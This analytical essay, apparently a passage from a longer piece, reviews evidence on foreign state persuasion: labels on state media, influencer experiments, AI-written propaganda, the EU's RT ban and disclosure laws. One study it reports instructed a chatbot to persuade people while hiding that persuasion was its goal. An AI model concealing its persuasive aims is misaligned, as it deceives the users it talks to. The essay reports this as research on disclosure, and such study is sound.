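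The two sets of videos differed in content as well as source. The influencers mostly showed electric cars, fast trains and modern cities. The state accounts' feeds included Foreign Ministry attacks on American tariffs and Chinese soldiers marching in Moscow. Incerti and colleagues say that their experiment can't separate the effect of the source from that of the content.

The state video with the worst estimated effect showed a Chinese policeman trying to control monkeys on a rural road, which has nothing to do with tariffs or armies. This suggests that the source mattered, perhaps because the outlet's name put people off. But the researchers warn that other videos in the same feed can distort the estimate for any single one, so this result may be due to videos about soldiers.

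The researchers also warned all participants beforehand that they might see content from the Chinese government. The influencers still persuaded people, though a general warning is weaker than a label on a particular video.

Two of the three researchers, Incerti and Mattingly, had worked on the 19-country study, and they expected state media to raise opinions of China again. Several things could explain why it didn't. North Americans had been hard to win over in the earlier study too. That study used a representative set of Chinese messages, which promoted growth and competence, while the TikTok study weighted its selection of videos by popularity. A clip that attacks the United States may be popular for reasons that don't help China. The questions in the two studies also differed, and someone can come to think that China's government delivers growth without liking China any better.

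The TikTok results suggest that state media increased support for cooperation with China on trade and security among people who had to watch, even though it didn't improve ratings of China itself. Incerti and colleagues urge caution because this finding doesn't hold up under every correction for the number of outcomes they tested. Carter and Carter similarly found that RT changed what Americans wanted from foreign policy but not their view of the Russian government.

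Named state accounts did not drive viewers away. People who could skip watched an average of 27% of each state video, almost the same as the 28% for influencers and more than the 20% for popular entertainment accounts. The gap between influencers and state media was wider on TikTok itself, where about 10% of the influencer videos the researchers collected had reached 2.5 million views, compared with 5% of the state media videos.

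The openly attributed part of China's effort may therefore be the less effective part for an American audience. Incerti and colleagues warn that monitors who watch official outlets will miss people who repeat a state's message without formal ties to it. Some of these people may not need a state's money. The researchers estimate that the median pro-China influencer earned $400 to $800 a month from TikTok views, although they could not observe payments from governments or sponsors.

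Their paper also cites a field experiment by Chmel and colleagues during the 2024 American elections, in which social media creators substantially affected attitudes towards domestic politics. This suggests that influencers can persuade, but those creators weren't speaking for a foreign state.

### A newspaper with backing from Beijing

Kao's experiment is unusual because it ran for two weeks during a real campaign and measured voting as well as opinion. It concerned the China Times, a Taiwanese media group whose owner has large business interests in mainland China. Kao cites reports that the group takes editorial instructions and subsidies from Beijing.

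Before Taiwan's January 2020 election, Kao assigned half of the participants to a website with the group's political news, 20% to one with its entertainment news, and 30% to no website. The articles appeared as the China Times had published them, with its name but no notice about Beijing. Participants could earn about $5 extra if they averaged three minutes a day on the site. The day after the election, Kao asked them how they had voted.

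Support for Han Kuo-yu, Beijing's favoured candidate, rose by 20.3 percentage points among people assigned to the political news site, compared with 8.7 points in the entertainment group and 7.7 in the group with no website. Kao estimates that the political news raised support by 12.2 points (95% confidence interval 6.0 to 18.3), or about 12 extra votes for Han per hundred people assigned to the site.

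The hundred people in that calculation represent those who finished the study, 949 of the 2,077 who took the opening survey. About half of those invited to a website opened it, but 88.5% of those who opened it completed the final survey. The people whose votes Kao could count were therefore unusually engaged, and the effect on a typical voter might be smaller.

Most of the effect came from voters with no party affiliation and from those already friendly to China. The evidence suggested a backlash among sceptics of Beijing. Many China-friendly voters were also undecided about Han, an unconventional candidate, so the coverage may have settled their doubts more than it changed convictions. Han lost by 38.6% to 57.1%.

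Readers could see which newspaper they were reading, and the China Times already had a reputation as the major Taiwanese outlet closest to Beijing. But the website didn't plainly state Beijing's role, so the case is a hybrid of open branding and no open attribution to a state. Kao didn't test a version with a notice, so we can't tell how many of the 12 votes a notice would have prevented.

### Labels that viewers don't notice

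Experiments on labels come closer to answering that question. Nassetta and Gross (2020), in *State media warning labels can counteract the effects of foreign disinformation*, tested YouTube's notice that the Russian government funds RT. They ran two experiments on Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, with 580 people in April 2020 and 1,275 in July. Each had four groups:

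- a group that watched a video about birdwatching;
- a group that watched an RT video with no notice;
- a group that watched the RT video with YouTube's own notice underneath;
- a group that watched the RT video with the same words inside the frame, for ten seconds before and after.

In July the RT video claimed that elite media had invented stories about Russian interference. Without a notice, it reduced trust in mainstream news outlets by 5% compared with the birdwatching group. With YouTube's notice, the drop was smaller and only borderline significant. With the notice inside the video frame, trust was not detectably different from the birdwatching group's.

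These results compare each RT group with the birdwatching group, so they don't prove that the labelled groups differed from the unlabelled one. An effect can fall below the threshold of significance by chance. The group that saw the YouTube notice also watched on YouTube itself, with recommended videos beside the clip, while the others watched inside the survey. That difference may have made the notice look more or less effective, by an amount nobody can measure.

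The findings on what people noticed are clearer. In April, YouTube's notice was a pale grey box, and people who saw it were no more likely to know that RT was state-funded than people who saw no notice. By July, YouTube had changed the box to blue, and the notice raised the share who knew from about 41% to 51%. The version inside the video frame raised it to 64%.

Those figures limit what a label can do, even if we generously assume that a video persuades 10% of viewers who don't know a state paid for it and none of those who do.

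| Invented example, using July's figures | No notice | YouTube's notice | Notice inside the frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewers per hundred who don't know the source | 59 | 49 | 36 |
| Viewers per hundred whose minds change | 5.9 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

Even if knowing the source protected people completely, YouTube's notice would leave about five-sixths of the effect in place. The studies of RT suggest that knowing the source gives much less protection. Also, the participants in July were taking a survey, and people presumably pay more attention to a survey than to what they scroll past on a phone.

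Labels have larger effects when they expose a fake. In *Source alerts can reduce the harms of foreign disinformation*, Arnold, Reckendorf and Wintersieck (2021) showed 1,483 Americans memes based on real disinformation shortly before the 2020 election. The posts came from pseudonymous accounts and carried either no alert, an alert that the platform had determined the account belonged to a foreign government, or an alert that named the Russian government.

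| Fall in the chance of calling the claim true, compared with no alert | "Foreign government" alert | "Russian government" alert |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats, Twitter post | 26.4% | 23.2% |
| Republicans, Twitter post | 16.8% | 8.3% (borderline) |
| Democrats, Facebook post | No significant effect | 18.6% |
| Republicans, Facebook post | No significant effect | No significant effect |

In most cases, alerts also made people less willing to like or share the Twitter posts, but not the Facebook posts. Some of this unevenness may be noise, because the groups were small. Arnold and colleagues' *Experimental conditions and subjects appendix* (2021) lists only 54 people in the Republican Twitter group that saw no alert.

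An alert of this type names a government and reveals that the account's owner lied about who they were. A reader who learns that a supposed Texan works for Moscow has a reason to distrust the post beyond any dislike of Russia. A label on an embassy's account exposes no lie and adds little to what the account's name already shows. The experiment therefore supports labelling covert accounts that a platform has identified, but its results probably overstate the effect of labels on open ones.

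Another trial, *Russian Propaganda Hits its Mark*, used actual Russian propaganda. A label and a short media literacy video each made people less willing to "like" the material, but only those with particular news habits.

### What happened when X dropped its labels

X's removal of its state-media labels in 2023 looks like a natural experiment on real users. The Hill's *Russia, China, Iran state media see boost on X* reports a count by NewsGuard, which analyses news media and disinformation. Likes and reposts for 12 Russian, Chinese and Iranian state accounts rose 70%, from 2.93 million in the 90 days before the change to 4.98 million in the 90 days after.

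According to Michigan Public (2023), X had also removed the filters that limited how many people saw these accounts, and several of them began to gain followers sharply around 29 March, about three weeks before the labels disappeared. A post shown to more people will collect more likes even if readers react as before, so NewsGuard's figures can't separate the effects of the two changes.

The twelve accounts were also only part of the total. *State-controlled media experience sudden Twitter gains after unannounced platform policy change* (2023), from the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, counted at least 28 labelled accounts for CGTN, nine for RT and five for Iran's PressTV. A better test, which only X could have run, would have removed the labels from some accounts, left them on others and kept the filters the same for both.

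### Telling people that AI was involved

Early research on AI-written propaganda tested whether it could persuade people at all. In 2024, Josh Goldstein and colleagues published an experiment with more than 8,000 Americans that compared existing propaganda articles with versions written by GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Among people who had read no article on the subject, 24% agreed with the propaganda's main claim, compared with 47% of those who read articles from real covert campaigns and 44% of those who read GPT-3's versions.

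Models have since become much better persuaders. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports that several trials in 2025 found that leading models could match or beat human persuaders. Those trials mostly tested arguments and conversations about policy, not state propaganda, and people are easier to persuade in an attentive conversation than through a post in a feed.

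Telling readers that AI wrote a message doesn't seem to make it less persuasive. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans a message by OpenAI's GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some people that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. Across all three groups, support for the policy rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points, well within the range of chance.

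Nearly everyone in the AI group believed the label, so they hadn't overlooked it. Older people did react less well to an AI label than to a human one. Gallegos and colleagues chose four obscure and not very partisan policies because people with weak opinions are easier to persuade, which gives a label more persuasion to reduce.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested a stronger disclosure. In July 2026, they had 1,500 British adults discuss one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot running on a version of GPT-5.6. Every participant learned that the conversation came from a campaign promoting the policy. The researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade with facts and evidence and not to reveal that persuasion was its goal.

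| What participants saw | Average change in support, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| A prominent AI label, before and during the chat | 13.1 points |
| The AI label and the chatbot's actual instructions | 6.3 points |

The plain label failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, with or without a label, 98% or 99% of people said they had been talking to one.

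Participants learned something new from the instructions, and the persuasive effect fell by half. Those who read the instructions argued back more in their heads, found the conversation more manipulative and wanted stronger penalties for the campaign. They didn't leave early, and they wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no disclosure.

This is the strongest evidence here that disclosure can weaken persuasion, and it suggests that telling audiences what a sender is trying to do works better than telling them who or what the sender is. Most state media labels only identify the sender. But the disclosed instructions included an order to hide the goal, so it is unclear whether people reacted to the goal or to the attempt to hide it. An embassy that campaigns openly has no such order to disclose, so stating its aims might have less effect. Even in this experiment, half of the persuasive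 effect remained after full disclosure.

### Why the results differ, and what they leave out

The studies conflict less when compared by what each disclosure added. An AI label on a chatbot added no new information. A funding notice on RT, when viewers noticed it, added a fact that many of them lacked. An alert on a fake account exposed a lie, and the chatbot's instructions exposed a plan. The effects get larger roughly in that order, but this pattern comes from separate studies with different samples, topics and scales, and nobody has tested it directly.

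Prior opinion also matters. Beijing's messages worked better on people who were undecided or friendly, and annoyed some who were hostile. A source's name could therefore help a state in one country and harm it in another, so a single figure for how much a label weakens state persuasion is unlikely to apply everywhere.

Several features of these experiments push the measured effects up, including that some forced people to watch. Incerti and colleagues cite work by Egami and colleagues, who found that few people choose to watch CGTN, and that those who would be most persuaded by it are the least likely to watch. A video that wins over 38% of people in a survey has no direct effect on people who never open it. Even pro-China influencers appear relatively rarely in TikTok feeds.

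Most of the studies also surveyed participants within minutes of the message. Kao waited until the day after the election, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite chatbot experiments whose effects lasted for weeks, but a four-minute session on a copied app is weak evidence about opinions a month later. Repetition could strengthen or weaken the effect, since someone who follows an influencer for a year sees far more than four minutes of videos but may also grow tired of them.

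Answering a survey also takes little effort. After the TikTok experiment, Incerti and colleagues invited participants to sign a petition that commemorated the Tiananmen protests and condemned the Chinese government. Neither the influencers nor the state media changed how many people signed. Kao measured votes, but only self-reported ones.

Results are weaker outside the laboratory. A study by Eady and colleagues, cited by Incerti and colleagues, found that exposure to Russia's covert Twitter campaign in 2016 had no discernible effect on attitudes or behaviour. *From Panic to Policy* (2024), a sceptical review, notes that recent research has not established any uniform causal link between online media and major changes in what people think or do. DiResta likewise treats it as an open question whether campaigns that use AI change public opinion.

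None of these experiments tested jokes posted by an embassy, the style Iran used in 2026. The closest example is from the TikTok study, where one of the fifteen most persuasive videos shows a Chinese influencer sitting in a Starbucks in China, imitating Donald Trump and eating a persimmon cake. The video raised opinions of China by an estimated 0.27 points on the four-point scale, but it came from an influencer's account, and nobody has tested the same joke under an embassy's name.

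## Rules based on who speaks or who pays

An embassy that signs its posts can't break a rule against deception, but it can break an actor-based rule, which depends on who is speaking, or a disclosure rule, which requires people to reveal who pays or directs them. The European Union has used actor-based rules the most, so its record is the best evidence of what happens when a state loses its open channels.

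### The EU's ban on RT and Sputnik

On 2 March 2022, six days after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the EU banned RT and Sputnik from television, radio and the internet. RT France sued, and the EU's General Court dismissed the case that July.

The court accepted that the ban on RT France limited freedom of expression but found the limit justified, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's press summary, *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-125/22* (2022). It reasoned that the Russian state funded the channel entirely, that the channel had supported Russia's aggression towards Ukraine before the invasion and justified it afterwards, and that the ban was temporary and reversible. None of these reasons depends on whether viewers knew who owned the channel, so EU law can restrict openly attributed persuasion. But the court stressed the extraordinary circumstances of a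 war on the EU's borders, and its reasoning would not obviously support banning a state broadcaster for routine praise of its own country.

Ó Fathaigh and Voorhoof (2022), in *RT France v. Council*, raised serious questions about the court's reasoning and called the judgment arguably "deeply-problematic". One of the court's reasons, that the ban was temporary, has also weakened. The ban was due to end on 31 July 2022, but the EU kept renewing it, and it still applied four years later.

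In July 2026 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled in a case about three people in Germany who face criminal proceedings for putting RT videos on a free website. *Judgment of the Court in Case C-67/25* (2026) holds that the EU's ban on broadcasting RT applies whether or not the activity makes money, and however little people broadcast. An unpaid admirer who puts RT's videos on a public website in the EU may therefore be committing a crime, although copying a ministry's video without being paid breaks none of the company rules described earlier.

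### What the ban did to pro-Russian content

Beetz, Lipinski and Maurer (2026), in *Verbieten, sanktionieren, bestrafen*, write that RT and other Russian state media have lost much of their relevance in the EU because of the EU's sanctions. Measurements from the first weeks of the sanctions at least partly support this claim.

Caesmann, Grigoletto and Gschwent (2026), in *Censorship in Democracy*, studied 677,780 tweets about the war by 146,633 users in seven European countries, some of them outside the EU. A language model labeled each tweet as pro-Russian, neutral or anti-Russian. Within the EU, they measured how much more posting changed after the ban among connected users, meaning those who had interacted with RT or Sputnik or with someone who had, than among unconnected users. They then subtracted the same difference for countries outside the EU, where the ban didn't apply, because the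 war itself was also changing what people posted. On this measure, connected users in the EU cut their pro-Russian output by 21.7%.

A simpler comparison of all users inside and outside the EU gives a fall of 13.6%, while the total number of tweets fell by 6.7%. This comparison is less reliable because anything else that affected only EU countries, such as the arrival of refugees, could explain part of the fall.

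Very little of the fall came from people who stopped citing RT, because only a handful had done so. Posts that never named the banned outlets fell by 13.1%. Caesmann and colleagues think that RT and Sputnik had given other users ready-made stories and shown them which ones fitted the Kremlin's line. In support, they found that the share of EU users' tweets on the outlets' five main topics of the day fell by 17% compared with users elsewhere. Other frequent posters of pro-Russian material also posted 14.5% less of it, so they didn't fill the gap.

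The data cover only the first two weeks after the ban, because Britain, which was part of the comparison group, then banned the outlets too. They also can't show whether people moved to other platforms.

A study of YouTube did find that some commenting moved to other pro-Kremlin channels after a ban. YouTube announced a worldwide block on Russian state media on 11 March 2022, citing its policy against content that denies or trivialises well-documented violence, so it justified a ban on particular speakers with a rule about content. Golovchenko, Pedersen and colleagues (2025), in *Information control on YouTube during Russia's invasion of Ukraine*, collected 12.3 million comments on 40 Russian-language channels. Comments on the banned channels fell from 12,517 a day to 23. Comments on ten pro-Kremlin channels that YouTube had not blocked rose from 1,199 a day to 2,513, and people who had commented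 on the banned channels more than doubled their activity on those ten.

The surviving channels gained about 1,300 comments a day, while the banned ones lost about 12,500. Even if displaced users wrote every extra comment, the sampled channels recovered only about a tenth of what the ban removed. The true share could be lower, because the baseline of 1,199 comments a day dates from before the invasion, which gave people more to comment on. It could be higher if viewers moved to channels outside the sample or to Telegram. Golovchenko and colleagues don't estimate the overall effect.

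### Copies without a name

The ban has been much weaker on the open web than on the platforms. ISD's *Holding the line* (2025) tested 58 web addresses of banned outlets with the three largest internet providers in each of six EU countries. The providers blocked access in 247 of the 1,044 cases, or 24%. German providers blocked the most, while Slovak providers blocked none because the law Slovakia had used to block pro-Russian sites had expired. The EU publishes the names of banned outlets but no list of their web addresses, so each provider has to work out which addresses to block.

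People who want RT can also get around a working block. Most providers block a site by refusing to translate its name into a network address, so a device that uses another company's translation service can still reach it. Germany had the strictest providers of the six countries, yet five banned sites each drew more than 50,000 visitors a month from there.

Some workarounds matter more here because they remove the attribution. RT registered an alternative web address four days after the ban, and DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) found that address still available in the EU. Channels on TikTok and Telegram translate banned outlets' material and repost it without credit. The Pravda Network, which France's disinformation agency exposed in 2024, republishes Russian state media and Telegram posts on more than 150 websites in over eighty languages.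 EEAS's *Russian hybrid threats*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service, describes sanctions on another such site, Euromore, which it calls an "unofficial media relay".

A ban can therefore shrink an audience and make the source harder to recognise for the people who remain. Suppose a million people in the EU read a signed RT article before the ban, and afterwards 100,000 read it on a mirror site and 200,000 read an uncredited translation. The audience has fallen by 70%, but the number who don't know the source has risen from almost none to 200,000. Whether the ban does more good than harm depends on how much RT's name protected its readers. Experiments on RT suggest that it protected them little, in which case the smaller audience matters more than the lost name.

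### Did the bans push Russia into hiding?

Sanctions forced RT to close its formal operations in the United States, Britain, Canada and the EU in 2022. Fortune's *Meta is banning Russian state media outlets like RT from its apps* (2024) reports that American prosecutors quoted an RT editor-in-chief as saying that RT had since built an "entire empire of covert projects" aimed at Western audiences. The secret funding of Tenet Media began in October 2023, after those closures, which is consistent with the quoted account.

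But Russia ran large covert campaigns, including the troll factory of 2015 to 2018, long before it lost RT's Western branches. An editor who has lost her open channels also has reason to boast about her covert ones. The bans probably moved some money and staff into covert work, but nobody has measured how much, or compared that work's audience with the one RT lost.

In September 2024, Meta banned RT and other Russian state media outlets worldwide for what DW's *Meta bans RT, other Russian state media networks* (2024) describes as the use of deceptive tactics. RT thus lost its open channels because of covert work. It had over 7 million followers on Facebook and more than a million on Instagram, according to de Guzman (2024), in *Meta Is Globally Banning Russian State Media on Its Apps*. Before the ban, Meta had labelled and demoted links to Russian state media and stopped the outlets from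 advertising, but it had blocked RT only where the EU and Britain asked. A state broadcaster with equally slanted coverage and no covert projects could have kept its pages.

### Sanctions on people who speak for themselves

In October 2024 the EU created a sanctions list for people and organisations that help Russia to destabilise other countries. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/2572* (2025) added twelve people to it in December. They include John Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff accused of running the CopyCop network of fake news sites from Moscow, and Fyodor Lukyanov, who edits a Russian foreign policy journal under his own name. The twelve also include Jacques Baud, a retired Swiss colonel, and Xavier Moreau, a French former officer. The Council says both men act as mouthpieces for pro-Russian propaganda and accuse Ukraine of orchestrating its own invasion,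 but it doesn't allege that either hid his identity or took Russian money.

The sanctions freeze a person's assets, forbid anyone in the EU to pay them, and ban them from entering or crossing EU territory. Baud lives in Brussels, so he can't lawfully travel home to Switzerland. In Verfassungsblog's *The EU Sanctions against Jacques Baud* (2026), the legal scholar Bernhard Wegener considers Baud's claim about the invasion misleading but legally protected as an opinion. He notes that the General Court accepted the RT ban because the Russian leadership controlled the channel, and that the Council has published no evidence of a similar link to Baud. The sanctions rules also cover "facilitating" Russian information manipulation, and Wegener asks whether any dissent from EU policy would fall outside that term.

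The Council's answer is that its formal ground is support for Russian government actions, not the opinion itself. In wartime a government may reasonably worry about helpers who are not employees. But a person who repeats Moscow's arguments because he believes them looks the same from outside as one who helps on purpose, and the published reasons don't distinguish between them. Euronews (2025) quotes an analyst, Letoqueux, who thinks Baud and Moreau had a modest impact through their own channels, because their followers already agreed with them, and a larger one through the mainstream media that invited them on.

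The EU has since listed more such people. By 2025 it had sanctioned the social media figure Nathalie Yamb, who the Council said "has adopted Moscow's language" against France in Africa, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU sanctions nine Russians and six entities for hybrid threats* (2025). The Council also cited her links to an organisation with ties to Russian private military companies. In November 2026 the EU listed 24 employees of the firm behind the Doppelganger campaign and six pro-Kremlin commentators, according to Martin's *EU sanctions pro-Russia hackers, two dozen staff at Kremlin disinformation contractor* (2026). The Irish Times' *Chay Bowes put on EU sanctions list for allegedly spreading Russian ‘propaganda’* (2026) reports that the Irish commentator was listed the same day over his work for RT.

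Moreau's lawsuit didn't settle whether such listings are lawful. The General Court dismissed it because he filed too late, as Lester (2026) explains in *EU General Court finds Moreau’s delisting application is out of time*.

### Disclosure laws and an honest influencer deal

Disclosure laws require someone to reveal who is behind a message but don't restrict its content. Suppose a foreign ministry pays an influencer to make videos about a border dispute, and she announces the payment in each one.

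In the United States, FARA, the 1938 law that required the filings on Israel's campaigns, requires her to register and label the videos, but then allows her to publish whatever she likes. She must register even if she is honest with her viewers. The ministry's own diplomats are exempt, so the Act doesn't cover an embassy's posts.

In a February 2025 memorandum, Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under FARA only for conduct that resembles traditional espionage. She also directed the unit that runs the register towards civil enforcement and guidance, and disbanded an FBI task force on foreign influence. Since then, influencers who hide payments have faced less risk of prosecution. Firms such as Bridges Partners and Clock Tower X still register, so weaker enforcement does the most harm to viewers of those who don't. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum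 in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* describes American enforcement as reactive and case by case. It adds that the Justice Department set up a task force in January 2026 to challenge state laws on AI, including those that make automated accounts identify themselves.

Britain's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme, which began on 1 July 2025, has two tiers. The first covers arrangements in which any foreign power directs someone to influence British elections, government decisions, parliament or parties. It exempts public communications if the audience can reasonably tell that they come from the foreign power or follow its direction, which makes deception part of the legal test. The second tier covers Russia and Iran, and requires people to register almost anything that either state directs them to do in Britain, openly or not.

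The EU's regulation on political advertising has applied in full since October 2025. It covers paid messages designed to influence a vote or a law, including those by influencers, and requires a label that names the sponsor. In the three months before an election, it also bars sponsors from outside the EU from advertising about that election, except for resident foreigners who can vote in it. Meta and Google stopped selling political advertisements in the EU instead of complying.

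| Law | The influencer discloses the payment | She hides it |
|---|---|---|
| FARA | Legal if she registers and labels the videos | Illegal, but criminal charges are now unlikely |
| Britain, most countries | No need to register if the ministry's direction is clear | Illegal if she is trying to sway British politics and hasn't registered |
| Britain, Russia and Iran | Legal only if she registers | Legal only if she registers |
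| EU political advertising | Legal with a label if the videos target a vote or law; banned for foreign sponsors close to the election concerned | Illegal if the videos target a vote or law |

Only the EU bans the openly disclosed deal outright, and only for a few months. Its regulation probably wouldn't cover a video about the border dispute that mentions no vote or pending law.

### Reasons to police only deception

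A deception test lets a company remove a network of fake accounts posing as Americans without judging whether their opinions on tariffs are right. Critics can reply that the test still favours some speakers, because Iran loses its fake nurse accounts while a rich state with a well-known broadcaster keeps its accounts, even if both tell the same story. But the poorer state can also speak openly, as Iran's embassies did at little cost.

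Audiences have an interest as well. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the US Supreme Court unanimously struck down a law under which the Post Office held back "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont, a publisher of pamphlets, had objected when the Post Office held a copy of the *Peking Review* addressed to him. The court relied on the rights of the American reader, not those of the Chinese government, and reasoned that having to ask officials for such material would deter people from reading it.

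*Lamont* limits only the American government, so a private company may still refuse to carry the *Peking Review*. The principle behind the ruling is harder to dismiss when a few companies control what most people see. But Lamont's magazine was addressed to him, while a recommendation algorithm can show a state's video to people who never asked for it. A platform could stop recommending state accounts to people who don't follow them and still leave the accounts available to anyone who looks for them, much as TikTok has done with some state media.

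Democracies also use AI to persuade in public. In March 2025 the White House's X account posted an AI-generated cartoon of a weeping woman whom immigration officers had arrested. A rule against AI-made government messaging would cover that post as well as Tehran's. One could argue that invading or repressive governments should be treated more strictly, as the RT ruling treated an outlet that spread propaganda for an aggressive war. Companies would then have to rank governments, and few would want to rank their own.

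Bans can also reduce trust in a democracy. Caesmann and colleagues surveyed 900 people in Germany, France and Italy and told half of them about the RT ban. That half rated the EU's commitment to free speech and independent media 0.09 standard deviations lower, a small difference that was significant only at the 10% level. ISD's *Banning RT and Sputnik across Europe* found that conspiracy groups took the ban as a sign that elites were hiding the truth.

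### Reasons to go further

The argument for stricter rules begins with states' greater resources. A state can pay for messages that no market would support, and AI lowers the cost of translating and adapting them. An individual who disagrees with a foreign ministry has nothing comparable. That is a good reason to worry about volume, but volume alone doesn't explain Iran's success. A few very popular posts drew a large share of its official accounts' views, and limits on how much a state may post would not have stopped a few humorous posts.

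A second argument is that reposting can strip a signed video of its source, so a company can't rely on the signature to last. This supports using marks that stay with the video, but it doesn't clearly support removing the original, because the EU's experience suggests that unsigned copies stay in circulation after a removal.

The usual remedies also work poorly against open campaigns. Brandt says that nobody can fact-check a joke and that a heavy response to plastic toys would make Washington look frightened. She wants the United States to rebuild its public broadcasting abroad, including coverage that is critical of America. Her remedy is also a form of persuasion, and it depends on other governments tolerating open foreign broadcasts.

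Labelling is a middle course between suppressing state persuasion and doing nothing, and the Supreme Court allowed it in *Meese v. Keene* (1987). Barry Keene, a California state senator, wanted to show three Canadian government films about nuclear war and acid rain. FARA then classed such material as "political propaganda" and required the distributor to label it. Keene feared that the term would damage him politically. The Court upheld the law five to three because it banned nothing and gave viewers more information. The dissenters thought that an official finding of propaganda would itself put people off. Congress partly accepted their concern in 1995, when it replaced "political propaganda" with "informational materials".

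The case also shows that an even-handed rule, one that labels every government's messages, would apply to Canada's film board as well as to RT. The films came from a friendly democracy, and one of them had won an Academy Award.

In *Tapping into America's Distaste for Forever Wars*, the American think tank CSIS studies 9,012 posts connected to 19 Bluesky accounts during the Iran war and proposes labels for state-sponsored posts. But CSIS chose the accounts because they behaved like known Iranian operations and says it can't prove any link to Iran, so a platform could not honestly label them state-sponsored on that evidence.

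### Four options for an AI developer

A developer could refuse all government and state-media customers. Anthropic and OpenAI already refuse those from some countries through their region limits. A refusal would probably hurt a state less than the EU's ban hurt RT, because audiences follow a broadcaster and don't care which model drafts its captions. The newsroom could also switch to a model run on its own computers, as other propagandists have. A blanket refusal would also stop health ministries from using the model for translation. A narrower refusal could copy the RT ruling and cover only government-controlled outlets that justify a war of aggression, but the developer would then have to decide which wars meet that description.

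Provenance marks would leave customers free to publish. Today's watermarks don't name the customer. EBU Spotlight found one in a video shared by an Iranian embassy, and it identified Google's tools but not who had used them. A developer could add a verified government customer's name to the file, so that a platform could display it even on copies. Naming every customer would endanger dissidents, so the mark should apply only to state bodies. The mark would be lost when someone retypes or translates text, which is the newsroom's main product.

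A developer could follow FARA's approach and publish a list of its government and state-media customers by country, with rough figures for what they produce and in which languages. That would give researchers part of what threat reports leave out. Governments would object to revealing military and diplomatic work, and intermediaries would hide some customers. In the Esther Project, the developer might have seen only an influencer in Florida, and not Havas, Bridges Partners or the Israeli government. The list would be incomplete, but it would be little burden to honest customers, who by definition already publish under their own names.

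Finally, a developer could leave openly attributed persuasion alone and treat itself as a translation bureau or a speechwriter. Anthropic's and OpenAI's current rules are close to this outside elections and excluded regions, as long as the content is true. The case for this approach is strongest when the content is posted on a platform that can see the embassy's name, decide how widely to recommend the post, and keep a label on it. It is weaker for state articles published on the open web, where readers get the article directly from the newsroom.
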